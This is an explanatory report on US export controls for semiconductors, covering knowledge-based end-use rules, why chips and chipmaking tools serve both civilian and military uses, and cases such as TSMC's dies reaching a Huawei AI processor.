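# Why semiconductors built for restricted uses are hard to identify, and why export rules based on the seller's knowledge are hard to enforce

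## What are export controls on chips, and which of them depend on what the seller knows?

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They cover weapons as well as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Almost every semiconductor, or chip, is a dual-use good. The same model of processor can manage a hospital's records or run a missile designer's simulations, and the same factory machines can make processors for either customer.

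In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, administers the controls on dual-use goods. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licences and investigates violations. It does not always write the rules alone. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for its newest chip rule, BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

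A licence is BIS's permission for a stated item to go to a stated buyer for a stated use. Most exports don't need one. When the EAR require a licence, BIS can refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions. For example, the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January sets out terms for licences to send certain advanced chips to China. These include limiting shipments to China and Macau to half of what goes to customers in the United States, and having an outside laboratory check every shipment before it leaves the country.

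The EAR apply outside the United States. They cover US-made goods shipped from one foreign country to another, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out in *Steps for Using the EAR*, extends them to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, or with major equipment derived from it. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so BIS can use this rule to require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and sells to a Chinese one.

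### What each company in the supply chain can see

For example, an American company might design a processor for data centres but own no factory. The company knows more about the chip than anyone else does, including its speed, the memory it needs and the market it is for. It also knows its direct customers, but it may have little idea who will be running the chip two years later.

The designer sends the layout, a file describing the shapes on each layer of the chip, to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry knows the manufacturing process and the chip's size, and it can estimate the number of transistors, but the layout doesn't state the chip's purpose. If the customer is a small, unknown design house, the foundry may also have to take its word about who the design is really for.

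The foundry sends the silicon to a packager, also called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company). The packager cuts out the individual chips, mounts them, often beside stacks of fast memory, and tests them. A large processor with a lot of fast memory next to it is probably for artificial intelligence or scientific computing, but the memory does not identify the owner. Companies at this stage wanted more guidance on what to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as a response to public requests and a way to help foundries and packagers comply.

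A distributor may come next, although designers often sell the most expensive processors straight to server makers. Cheap chips can pass through several distributors in a row. A distributor sees a part number, a quantity, a delivery address and whatever the buyer writes about the intended use. The server maker sees more, because an order for thousands of machines with eight processors each and fast links between them can only be for a data centre. But its customer may be a reseller or a leasing company. The data-centre operator comes last, and often rents computing power to tenants who never own a chip. The operator knows the tenants' accounts and how much computing each one uses, but the tenants don't have to tell it what they are computing.

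Companies at the start of the chain therefore hold most of the technical facts about the chip, and those at the end hold most of the facts about its use. The EAR deal with this by treating each handover as a separate event, so an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another and a transfer within a foreign country can each need a licence. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an advanced foreign-made chip that falls under the EAR stays under them after someone builds it into a foreign board or server. This means any company in the chain can be "the seller" whose knowledge counts.

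### Controls on the item, the user and the use

BIS tells exporters to establish five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Most chip controls depend on one of these facts.

An item-based control requires a licence because of what the item is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, with technical limits for many entries, and a chart that shows which destinations need a licence for which entries. For example, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed controls on certain advanced data-centre processors. A seller can find out whether a chip is among them by comparing its performance with published limits. A seller who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the chip, and BIS must answer.

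An end-user control requires a licence because of who receives the item. The best-known example is the Entity List, BIS's published list of restricted buyers. Saif Khan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes one listing in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020). In 2018, BIS listed the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still getting its machines running. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and the Dutch firm ASML quickly followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Other Chinese factories went on buying the same machines.

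An end-use control requires a licence because of what the item will be used for. For example, the supercomputer rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers ordinary processors. A seller may need no licence to ship such a processor to a laptop maker in China, but does need one if they know it is going into a supercomputer there.

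Item-based controls do not depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. A seller who misclassifies an item still needs the licence. Controls on named buyers depend only a little on the seller's knowledge, since anyone can look up a name, although a front company can hide a listed buyer. The seller's knowledge decides the case under end-use controls, and under end-user controls that describe a class of buyer without naming every member.

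The military rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* combines the two methods. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, which is complete for Chinese military end users located in other countries but incomplete for companies inside China. A seller must judge for itself whether an unlisted company in China counts as a military end user. The definition includes the armed services, the national police, and any company whose activities are meant to support military end uses.

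### The main rules that turn on knowledge

These rules are all in Part 744 of the EAR. Each depends on what the seller knows at the time of the export, re-export or transfer, and "know" covers more than positive knowledge, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024). In the table, "embargoed countries" means China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. An advanced-node chip is made with a process finer than a limit in the EAR, which for logic chips means the 16/14-nanometre generation and below.

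| Section of the EAR | Goods it covers | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2, nuclear | Any item under the EAR | The item will serve, directly or indirectly, nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside international safeguards, or certain fuel-cycle plants, in any country not on an exempt list |
| 744.3, missiles and drones | Any item under the EAR | The item will help to make or run rockets or drones with a range of 300 km or more in certain countries, or ones of any range that deliver weapons of mass destruction |
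| 744.4, chemical and biological | Any item under the EAR | The item will help to make, stockpile or use chemical or biological weapons |
| 744.21, military | Items on a special list for China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela; any item for Russia and Belarus | The item is meant, wholly or partly, for a military end use or a military end user |
| 744.22, military intelligence | Any item under the EAR | The item is meant, wholly or partly, for the intelligence arm of the armed forces of China, Russia or certain other countries, or for military equipment that supports it |
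| 744.23, supercomputers | Specified chips, computers and components | The item will go into, or help to build or run, a supercomputer in an embargoed country |
| 744.23, chip factories | Any item under the EAR | The item will help to develop or make chips at a factory in an embargoed country that makes advanced-node chips |
| 744.24, data centres | Advanced chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology | The item is going to a data centre, anywhere, that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power |

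The table leaves out some smaller provisions, including section 744.17, on microprocessors for military uses, and the parts of section 744.23 on chip-design software and on components for Chinese toolmakers.

The nuclear rule, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (August 2026 text), applies only if the seller knows that the item "will be used" in the forbidden activity. The military rules depend on what the item is intended for, and a partly military purpose is enough, so a processor for a laboratory that does mostly civilian work and some work on army radars could need a licence. The military-intelligence rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers far fewer buyers but every kind of item, including goods not on the Commerce Control List.

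Some of the rules also apply when the seller knows only some of the relevant facts. A company needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going into drones in one of the countries of concern for missiles but cannot find out the drones' range. Section 744.23 has a similar provision for chip factories in China. A company needs a licence to sell chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology to a factory there if it knows they will be used to develop or make chips but does not know whether the factory makes advanced-node chips.

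BIS can notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for a specific item, buyer or use, but under the nuclear, missile, military and chip-factory sections, a company must comply even if it has received no letter. A licence under an item-based rule also does not exempt a sale from the controls on end uses and end users. The January 2026 conditions for chips to China require that neither kind of control forbids the sale.

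### Where the rules came from

Governments wanted rules about use because no list can name every ordinary item that could serve a weapon. A list sorts goods by their technical features, but a missile contains many parts with no special features, such as common processors, memory and power regulators. Leaving these parts off the list lets a weapons programme buy them like anyone else, while adding them makes every foreign maker of washing machines wait for a licence. A rule about use can block the sale of a part for missiles and still allow it for washing machines, but the seller has to find out what the buyer will use it for.

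Iraq's purchases for its weapons programmes moved governments to act. During the 1980s it bought machine tools, computers and electronics from Western companies, and many of these goods were too ordinary to be on the control lists of the time. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It led to rules that required American exporters to get a licence for even ordinary goods if they knew the goods were going to missile, chemical or biological weapons projects of concern. A similar rule for nuclear work already existed. Such rules became known as catch-all controls, and the European Community included one in its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994.

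In June 2007 BIS cautiously extended the method to conventional arms in China. The rule covered only items on a special list, and it applied to military uses but not to military users. The 2019 version, reproduced in LegalFix's *Restrictions on certain 'Military end uses' in the People's Republic of China*, still covered only military end uses in China, although it covered military end users in Russia and Venezuela. On a plain reading, a Chinese army office could buy a listed item as long as it had nothing to do with military equipment.

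BIS closed that gap in April 2020. It added Chinese military end users, lengthened the list of items and widened the definition of military end use to include anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair or production of military items. Khan judged later that year that the controls on military buyers covered central processors, reprogrammable chips and custom AI chips, but probably not graphics processors (GPUs), the type most common in AI work. GPUs were not on the general list for China either, so in 2020 neither the list nor the military rule clearly stopped a Chinese weapons laboratory from buying them. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) then added the military-intelligence rule and extended it to certain activities by Americans in support of military-intelligence buyers.

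In October 2022, BIS issued new limits on the chips themselves and an end-use control based on the type of facility. The control applies to a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China whether its owner is military or civilian. BIS pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to the needs of the armed forces. Under such a policy, asking whether a buyer is military is less useful.

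Section 744.24 shifted the focus again, from who owns the machines to who rents them. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips for their own data centres abroad. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. That equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains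 that the rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after the sale, even if the company that then holds the chips had no part in the original transaction.

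## Why can a chip for restricted use look like an ordinary one?

A chip's function depends largely on software that its owner loads after buying it, and chipmakers usually sell the same model to every industry that wants it. Some chips have properties that few civilian buyers need, but these chips make up a small part of the market.

### Software decides what most processors do

A central processor carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. A program is a long list of these instructions, and the chip's owner can replace it at any time without changing the hardware. The chipmaker doesn't supply these programs and normally never sees them.

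Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same circuits can also run neural networks and many simulations of airflow or explosions, because all of these tasks involve multiplying by a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. To rotate a three-dimensional shape on a screen, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of each corner by a matrix. A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a much larger one. A chip's design gives some hints about its intended use, since 64-bit arithmetic is useful mainly in science and engineering and 8-bit arithmetic mainly in AI, but an inspector can't tell from the circuits whether the engineer using the chip works for a carmaker or a missile laboratory.

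The owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can change its circuit as well as its program. The maker ships a grid of small logic blocks joined by switches, with no function yet. When the chip powers up, it reads a configuration file, often from a separate memory chip, which sets what each block computes and how the blocks connect. Depending on the file, the same FPGA can convert video for a television studio or process radar echoes for a missile. An inspector cannot tell from a new FPGA which file the buyer plans to load.

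Some restricted uses depend on how many chips the owner puts together. The EAR, which the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes online, defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. If one chip has a peak of a twentieth of a petaflop at 64-bit precision, 2,000 of them in that space make a supercomputer. The same 2,000 chips could instead go to a hundred companies that each put 20 in their own servers.

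A government could avoid the problem by controlling every chip that is suitable for a restricted use, whatever its maker intended. The EAR use a similar test for missile technology, where equipment is "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for that purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified it accordingly. BIS gives the example of memory circuits built to military specifications, any of which would be capable of working in a guidance system. A similar control on ordinary processors would cover nearly all of them.

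### Armed forces buy commercial parts

Weapons makers also have financial reasons to use ordinary chips. Designing an advanced chip and preparing to manufacture it can cost $100 million or more before the first sale. A cost of $100 million comes to $10 per chip when spread over 10 million phones, but $10,000 per chip over 10,000 missiles. A weapons maker that buys from a commercial catalogue pays the lower price and gets a chip that civilian users have already tested in large numbers. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, directed the armed services to prefer commercial products and standards where they could. Chinese military units also buy commercial chips, according to their purchase records.

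Researchers have found such parts by taking weapons apart. The best-known study is *Silicon Lifeline* by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published in August 2022. The team inspected 27 Russian military systems that Ukrainian forces had captured or that Russia had fired at Ukraine, including cruise missiles, communications sets and electronic-warfare equipment.

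Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of them apparently from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Two companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western components, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*. Both sell tens of thousands of catalogue parts, many for routine jobs such as regulating power or converting a sensor's signal into numbers. Many of the foreign components are also used in household goods such as microwaves and are not under export controls, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022).

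The figure of 450 counts types of component, so it doesn't show how many chips Russia bought. The 27 systems were the ones investigators could obtain, and may not be typical of the Russian arsenal. Markings on a chip can identify its maker, its model and often its date of manufacture, but not which distributor sold it or what the buyer said it was for. The study is good evidence that modern weapons work with ordinary parts, but much weaker evidence that any particular seller broke a rule. RUSI still argued that tighter restrictions and better enforcement could make it harder for Russia to replace its cruise missiles.

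### Chips whose properties do point to a use

Radiation-hardened chips are the clearest exception. In orbit, charged particles can flip a stored bit or cause a short circuit that destroys a chip, and a nuclear explosion can do similar damage. Makers can protect chips by putting an insulating layer under the transistors or storing each bit in several places. One criterion on the Commerce Control List is whether a chip can withstand a total dose of 5,000 gray, about a thousand times what would kill most people. Few buyers on the ground will pay for that much protection, so an order for such chips suggests a spacecraft, a nuclear weapon or equipment for use near a reactor.

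Even these chips don't show whether the spacecraft is military, and their legal status depends partly on how the maker describes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits FAQs* explains that a chip from an ordinary commercial production line does not become radiation-hardened because the US government buys or tests it. It counts as radiation-hardened only if the maker designed, rated, certified or otherwise described it as meeting the limits. Two chips could therefore survive the same dose, but the control would cover only one if only one maker put the figure on its data sheet. The Bureau's March 2024 *Clarification of Controls on Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits* also deals with computers and telecommunications equipment that contain such chips.

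Chips for extreme temperatures can also be hard to tell apart. The Commerce Control List covers many types of chip rated to operate above 125°C or below -55°C, as some parts of aircraft and missiles require. It exempts those designed for civilian cars and trains, since a chip beside an engine can get just as hot. A car chip and a missile chip may have the same temperature rating, so the exemption depends on which use the designer intended.

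### The "specially designed" test

Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover parts they don't name, as long as the parts are "specially designed" for a listed product. Entry 9A610.x, for instance, covers such parts for military aircraft. Whether a part qualifies often depends on its developer's plans and paperwork, even though the phrase "specially designed" seems to refer to the part's physical features.

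The current definition of "specially designed" took effect in October 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes it as "catch-and-release," meaning that the first half of the definition covers a wide range of items and the second half excludes some of them. A seller needs to apply the definition only if the relevant list entry contains the phrase "specially designed."

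The seller first checks whether development gave the item properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. BIS illustrates this with an entry for devices that set off explosives electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener to signal a bomb, but its short range and simple encoding suit a garage and fall short of what the entry describes. A transmitter with a longer range, stronger encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the standard. This is the only test for complete products and materials.

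A second, much wider condition in the definition covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed product. Read literally, it includes every chip in a military aircraft, however ordinary. The seller then looks for a release, an exception that takes the item out of the definition, and needs only one. In the table, "lightly controlled" means listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.

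| Release | What must be true | Where the proof comes from |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | The US government has already decided that the part belongs outside the "specially designed" entries | The written decision |
| (b)(2) | The part is a screw, washer, spring, wire, solder or similar simple item | The part itself |
| (b)(3) | The part matches one used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that is or was in production | A comparison of the two parts |
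| (b)(4) | The developer knew that the part would serve both controlled products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Records from the time of development |
| (b)(5) | The developer had no particular product, or type of product, in mind | Records from the time of development |
| (b)(6) | The developer knew that the part would serve both lightly controlled and unlisted products, or unlisted ones alone | Records from the time of development |

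Release (b)(4) covers parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Suppose a company develops a small power-control chip for a military aircraft and a delivery van, and has a marketing plan from the time that names both. The chip is not "specially designed" for the aircraft, even if the air force is the first customer or buys nearly all of the output, because BIS treats first use and market share as irrelevant. A rival then develops an identical chip but plans to sell it only for the aircraft. The rival's chip is "specially designed" until the van, or some other ordinary product, goes into production.

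The rival would also lose the release if it had planned for both markets but kept no records, because a company must prove its plans with documents from the time of development. These can include concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts. Developers therefore have good reason to write a civilian market into their plans early. Anyone who later resells the chip may have trouble proving that the release applies, because someone else holds the documents.

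Release (b)(3) reduces the effect. Once the van is in production, the rival can compare its own chip with the one in the van, and its original intent no longer matters. BIS applies the same reasoning to a seller who doesn't know why someone developed a component 20 years ago, but knows that it now goes into basic consumer goods. The match has to be close, though. A pump from a civilian aircraft still qualifies if an engineer reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but not if the engineer also strengthens it to pump at higher pressure.

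The test depends on what the developer knew, perhaps decades before the sale, whereas the end-use rules depend on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. Passing the test settles only how the part is classified, so the end-use rules still apply to it.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

A similar phrase helps to separate AI processors from gaming chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its entry for advanced chips, using limits on computing performance. Below the highest limit, the entry covered a chip only if its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Above that limit, the entry also covered consumer chips, but they could qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To use the exception for sales to China and other embargoed countries, the exporter had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

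According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the exporter's notification had to include, as evidence, the chip's performance figures, the parties, the quantity, the value and the expected use. It also had to include a data sheet or other document showing whether the chip was designed or marketed for data centres or for consumers. An exporter that had not designed the chip might not know some of the performance figures, and could then authorise BIS to ask the designer. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision also depended on the buyer, the use and the quantity.

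A maker can use the same die design, the layout of the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, in products on both sides of this line. Nvidia used its AD102 die design in the L40, a card for data centres, and in the RTX 4090, a card for gamers. The L40 came under the October 2023 control. Two months later, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, a slower gaming card for China that used the same design and stayed just below the highest performance limit. The card was outside the entry as a gaming product. If Nvidia had marketed it for data centres, its performance for its size would have brought it under the entry.

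Data sheets and advertisements are public, so a test based on them is easier to check than one based on a developer's private plans. But these materials describe the customers a company hopes for, and its actual customers may use the chip differently. Nvidia's licence terms for its gaming drivers have barred most data-centre use since 2017, presumably because some buyers were installing gaming cards in data centres.

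### What a foundry can work out from a design

A chip's layout doesn't state its purpose, so a foundry has to look for clues such as the number of transistors, which it estimates by multiplying the die's area by a typical density. For example, Nvidia's A100, an AI processor that TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes with a 7-nanometre process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, a 750-square-millimetre die would have just under 50 billion.

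In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this kind of estimate to give foundries a red flag: if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory common in AI processors, its sale probably needed a licence. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product above the limits. Two of the 750-square-millimetre dies in one package would have nearly 100 billion transistors, but the foundry would have seen only an order for dies below the 50 billion threshold.

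Transistor count is also only a rough guide to speed. A chip's peak speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how many operations each completes per cycle, and how many cycles it runs per second. A die that is mostly memory can have as many transistors as an AI processor but do far less arithmetic. An engineer who studied the layout might find thousands of identical arithmetic blocks and guess that the chip was for AI or graphics. However, BIS accepted that performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that contracts could forbid foundries from analysing the file. Foundries often work for competing designers, who don't want outsiders examining their designs.

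Even die area can be hard to calculate. BIS measures a chip's performance partly in relation to its area. According to the 2023 answers, that area includes the whole logic die, including any built-in memory, and every layer of stacked logic dies. It excludes high-bandwidth memory and any chiplets (small dies that share a package) with older, flat transistors. A foundry that makes one chiplet cannot calculate the total area unless someone tells it what else is going into the package.

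BIS therefore preferred to rely on two facts that others could check, the manufacturing process and the transistor count. The foundry knows the process directly and can confirm the transistor count with the packager. BIS built its January 2025 foundry rule around these facts, and the November 2026 rule left foundries fewer ways to treat a chip as uncontrolled, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

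These facts still don't show that a chip is meant for a restricted use. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes have been in use for about ten years and also produce chips for phones, televisions and cars. The article cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them against the new rule. An unnamed source complained that the rule affected smartphone and self-driving chips as well as data-centre chips. TSMC has not confirmed the report.

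### How TSMC's dies reached a Huawei AI processor

A layout also doesn't show who owns the design, as TSMC discovered in 2024. TSMC had once worked openly for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, making the main computing die for its first Ascend 910 AI processor from 2019. The finished processor combined this die with a second one for moving data in and out, four memory chips and two blank pieces for support, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions.

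Huawei launched a successor, the Ascend 910B, in 2022, and press reports said SMIC, China's largest foundry, made it. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, then obtained a Huawei card that it believed contained a 910B. Its analysis, published on 9 October 2024 according to Asia Times, indicated that TSMC had made the computing die. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that TechInsights had informed TSMC before publishing. In mid-October, TSMC suspended shipments to a customer in mainland China.

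TSMC said publicly that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had gone to the US government on its own initiative. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that the company told the Commerce Department about a suspicious order for something resembling Huawei's processor. TSMC also said it was "not aware" of being the subject of any investigation, in a statement quoted in TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC, triggering US export control investigation* (2024).

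Reuters and The Information soon named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* cites unnamed Reuters sources who said Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as an order. DatacenterDynamics' *China-based Sophgo implicated in TSMC-Huawei chip row, deny all allegations* reports that Sophgo denied ever having done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* cites two people who told Reuters that Sophgo's TSMC-made chip matched the one in the Ascend 910B, which is hard to reconcile with Sophgo's denial.

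It is harder to say whether TSMC should have noticed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry cannot tell who first developed a design, but argues that this one should have made TSMC suspicious. It had tens of billions of transistors, which makes a chip expensive to develop, and came from a little-known company with ties to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. TSMC had also made Huawei's earlier computing die, so it may have had an older design to compare with the new one, if its contracts allowed that.

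Sophgo had a plausible reason to order a large processor. It already designed its own AI and server chips, and its founder, Micree Zhan, also co-founded Bitmain, the largest designer of bitcoin-mining chips. Mining chips use advanced manufacturing processes too, so an expensive order from someone in that business was not obviously strange.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many dies Huawei received. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* cites a reported figure of nearly 3 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a lower figure and describes the 910B as a redesigned chip made by SMIC, without TSMC's involvement. This description conflicts with what TechInsights found inside the card. Both accounts could be partly right if Huawei used dies from two foundries in products with the same name,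 but this is a guess.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month as the foundry rule. In April, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a settlement could cost TSMC $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 per die for 3 million dies. For comparison, Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion.

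The US government would not need to prove that TSMC knew about Huawei in order to fine it. If the dies exceeded the performance limits, TSMC needed a licence to send them to any customer in China, whoever owned the design. As of April 2025 the government had taken no official action against TSMC, and it does not appear to have announced a charge or settlement since. TSMC became more careful about its customers. Early in 2025 it stopped working with PowerAIR, a company in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations.

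## Why can chipmaking tools not be sorted by the chips they will make?

A chip factory, or fab, needs more than a hundred different pieces of equipment. Most of them do jobs that every generation of chip requires, such as laying down a thin film, printing a pattern, etching material away or cleaning the wafer, the silicon disc that the fab later cuts into chips. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and names it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. A machine that works for both old and new nodes is "node-agnostic."

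When BIS tried to list the tools for advanced chips, it found that the list also covered tools commonly used for older ones. The October 2022 list included certain machines that deposit tungsten. One commenter objected that factories had used these machines for 90-nanometre chips for more than two decades, according to the revised rule on chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS narrowed that entry. It dropped another, on machines that deposit thin cobalt layers, because that entry also covered tools for 65-nanometre chips.

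The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) removed seven kinds of equipment from the China-wide control, including some etching, cleaning and lithography machines. The bureau accepted that these machines help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones.

### How an older machine prints finer lines

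A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens shrinks the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The factory washes away the exposed resist, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and starts again on the next layer. The finest pattern that one exposure can print is roughly:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

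The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The relevant deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion machines add a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a realistic k₁ of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nanometres, so the machine can print one line every 80 nanometres.

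The closest wires in a typical 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart (the "7" is only a trade name). Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print these wires in one exposure, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. But only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019.

A factory without EUV can use multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparse ones. To get a line every 40 nanometres:

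1. The factory covers the layer with a tough film called a hard mask and prints lines at 0, 80 and 160 nanometres, and so on.
2. It etches these lines into the hard mask and coats the wafer with fresh resist.
3. It prints the same pattern again, shifted by 40 nanometres, so the new lines fall at 40, 120 and 200.
4. It etches the new lines into the hard mask too, then transfers the combined pattern to the layer below.

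Both exposures were within the machine's limits. Another version of the method deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line, then removes the line and keeps the film. This doubles the number of lines with one exposure but needs more deposition and etching.

The extra steps take time. For a chip with 12 layers this fine, an EUV machine needs 12 exposures. An immersion machine needs 24 if the factory splits each layer in two, and 48 if it splits each in four. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

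Extra exposures also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If each one spoils 2 per cent of the chips, 78 per cent are still intact after the 12 extra exposures for double patterning, and 48 per cent after the 36 for quadruple patterning. Misalignment is a common cause of failure. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure lands 3 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres.

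SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. It used immersion machines, as TSMC had for its first 7-nanometre process in 2018. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, and it showed that a Chinese foundry could reach this node with a class of machine that ASML could still sell in China. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report on tool sales to China by the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML told the committee that nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres would also require advanced deposition and etching machines, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense. But a foundry with state support and a customer that cannot buy elsewhere may accept losses that TSMC would not.

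### What a seller must know about the factory

Because a seller cannot tell from the machine alone which chips it will make, the end-use control in section 744.23 depends on whether the seller knows that the destination building produces advanced-node chips. The definition of these chips sets a node limit, 16/14 nanometres, only for logic chips such as processors. A logic chip from an older node still counts if its transistors are not flat. NAND flash, which stores files, counts at 128 layers or more. DRAM, a computer's working memory, counts if it has a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the die.

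A commenter told BIS that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and that double patterning lets equipment intended for large features make small ones. BIS agreed, and defined the term using a table in a 2016 industry roadmap. This definition helps a seller classify a process it already knows about, but does not help it predict which process a machine will be used for.

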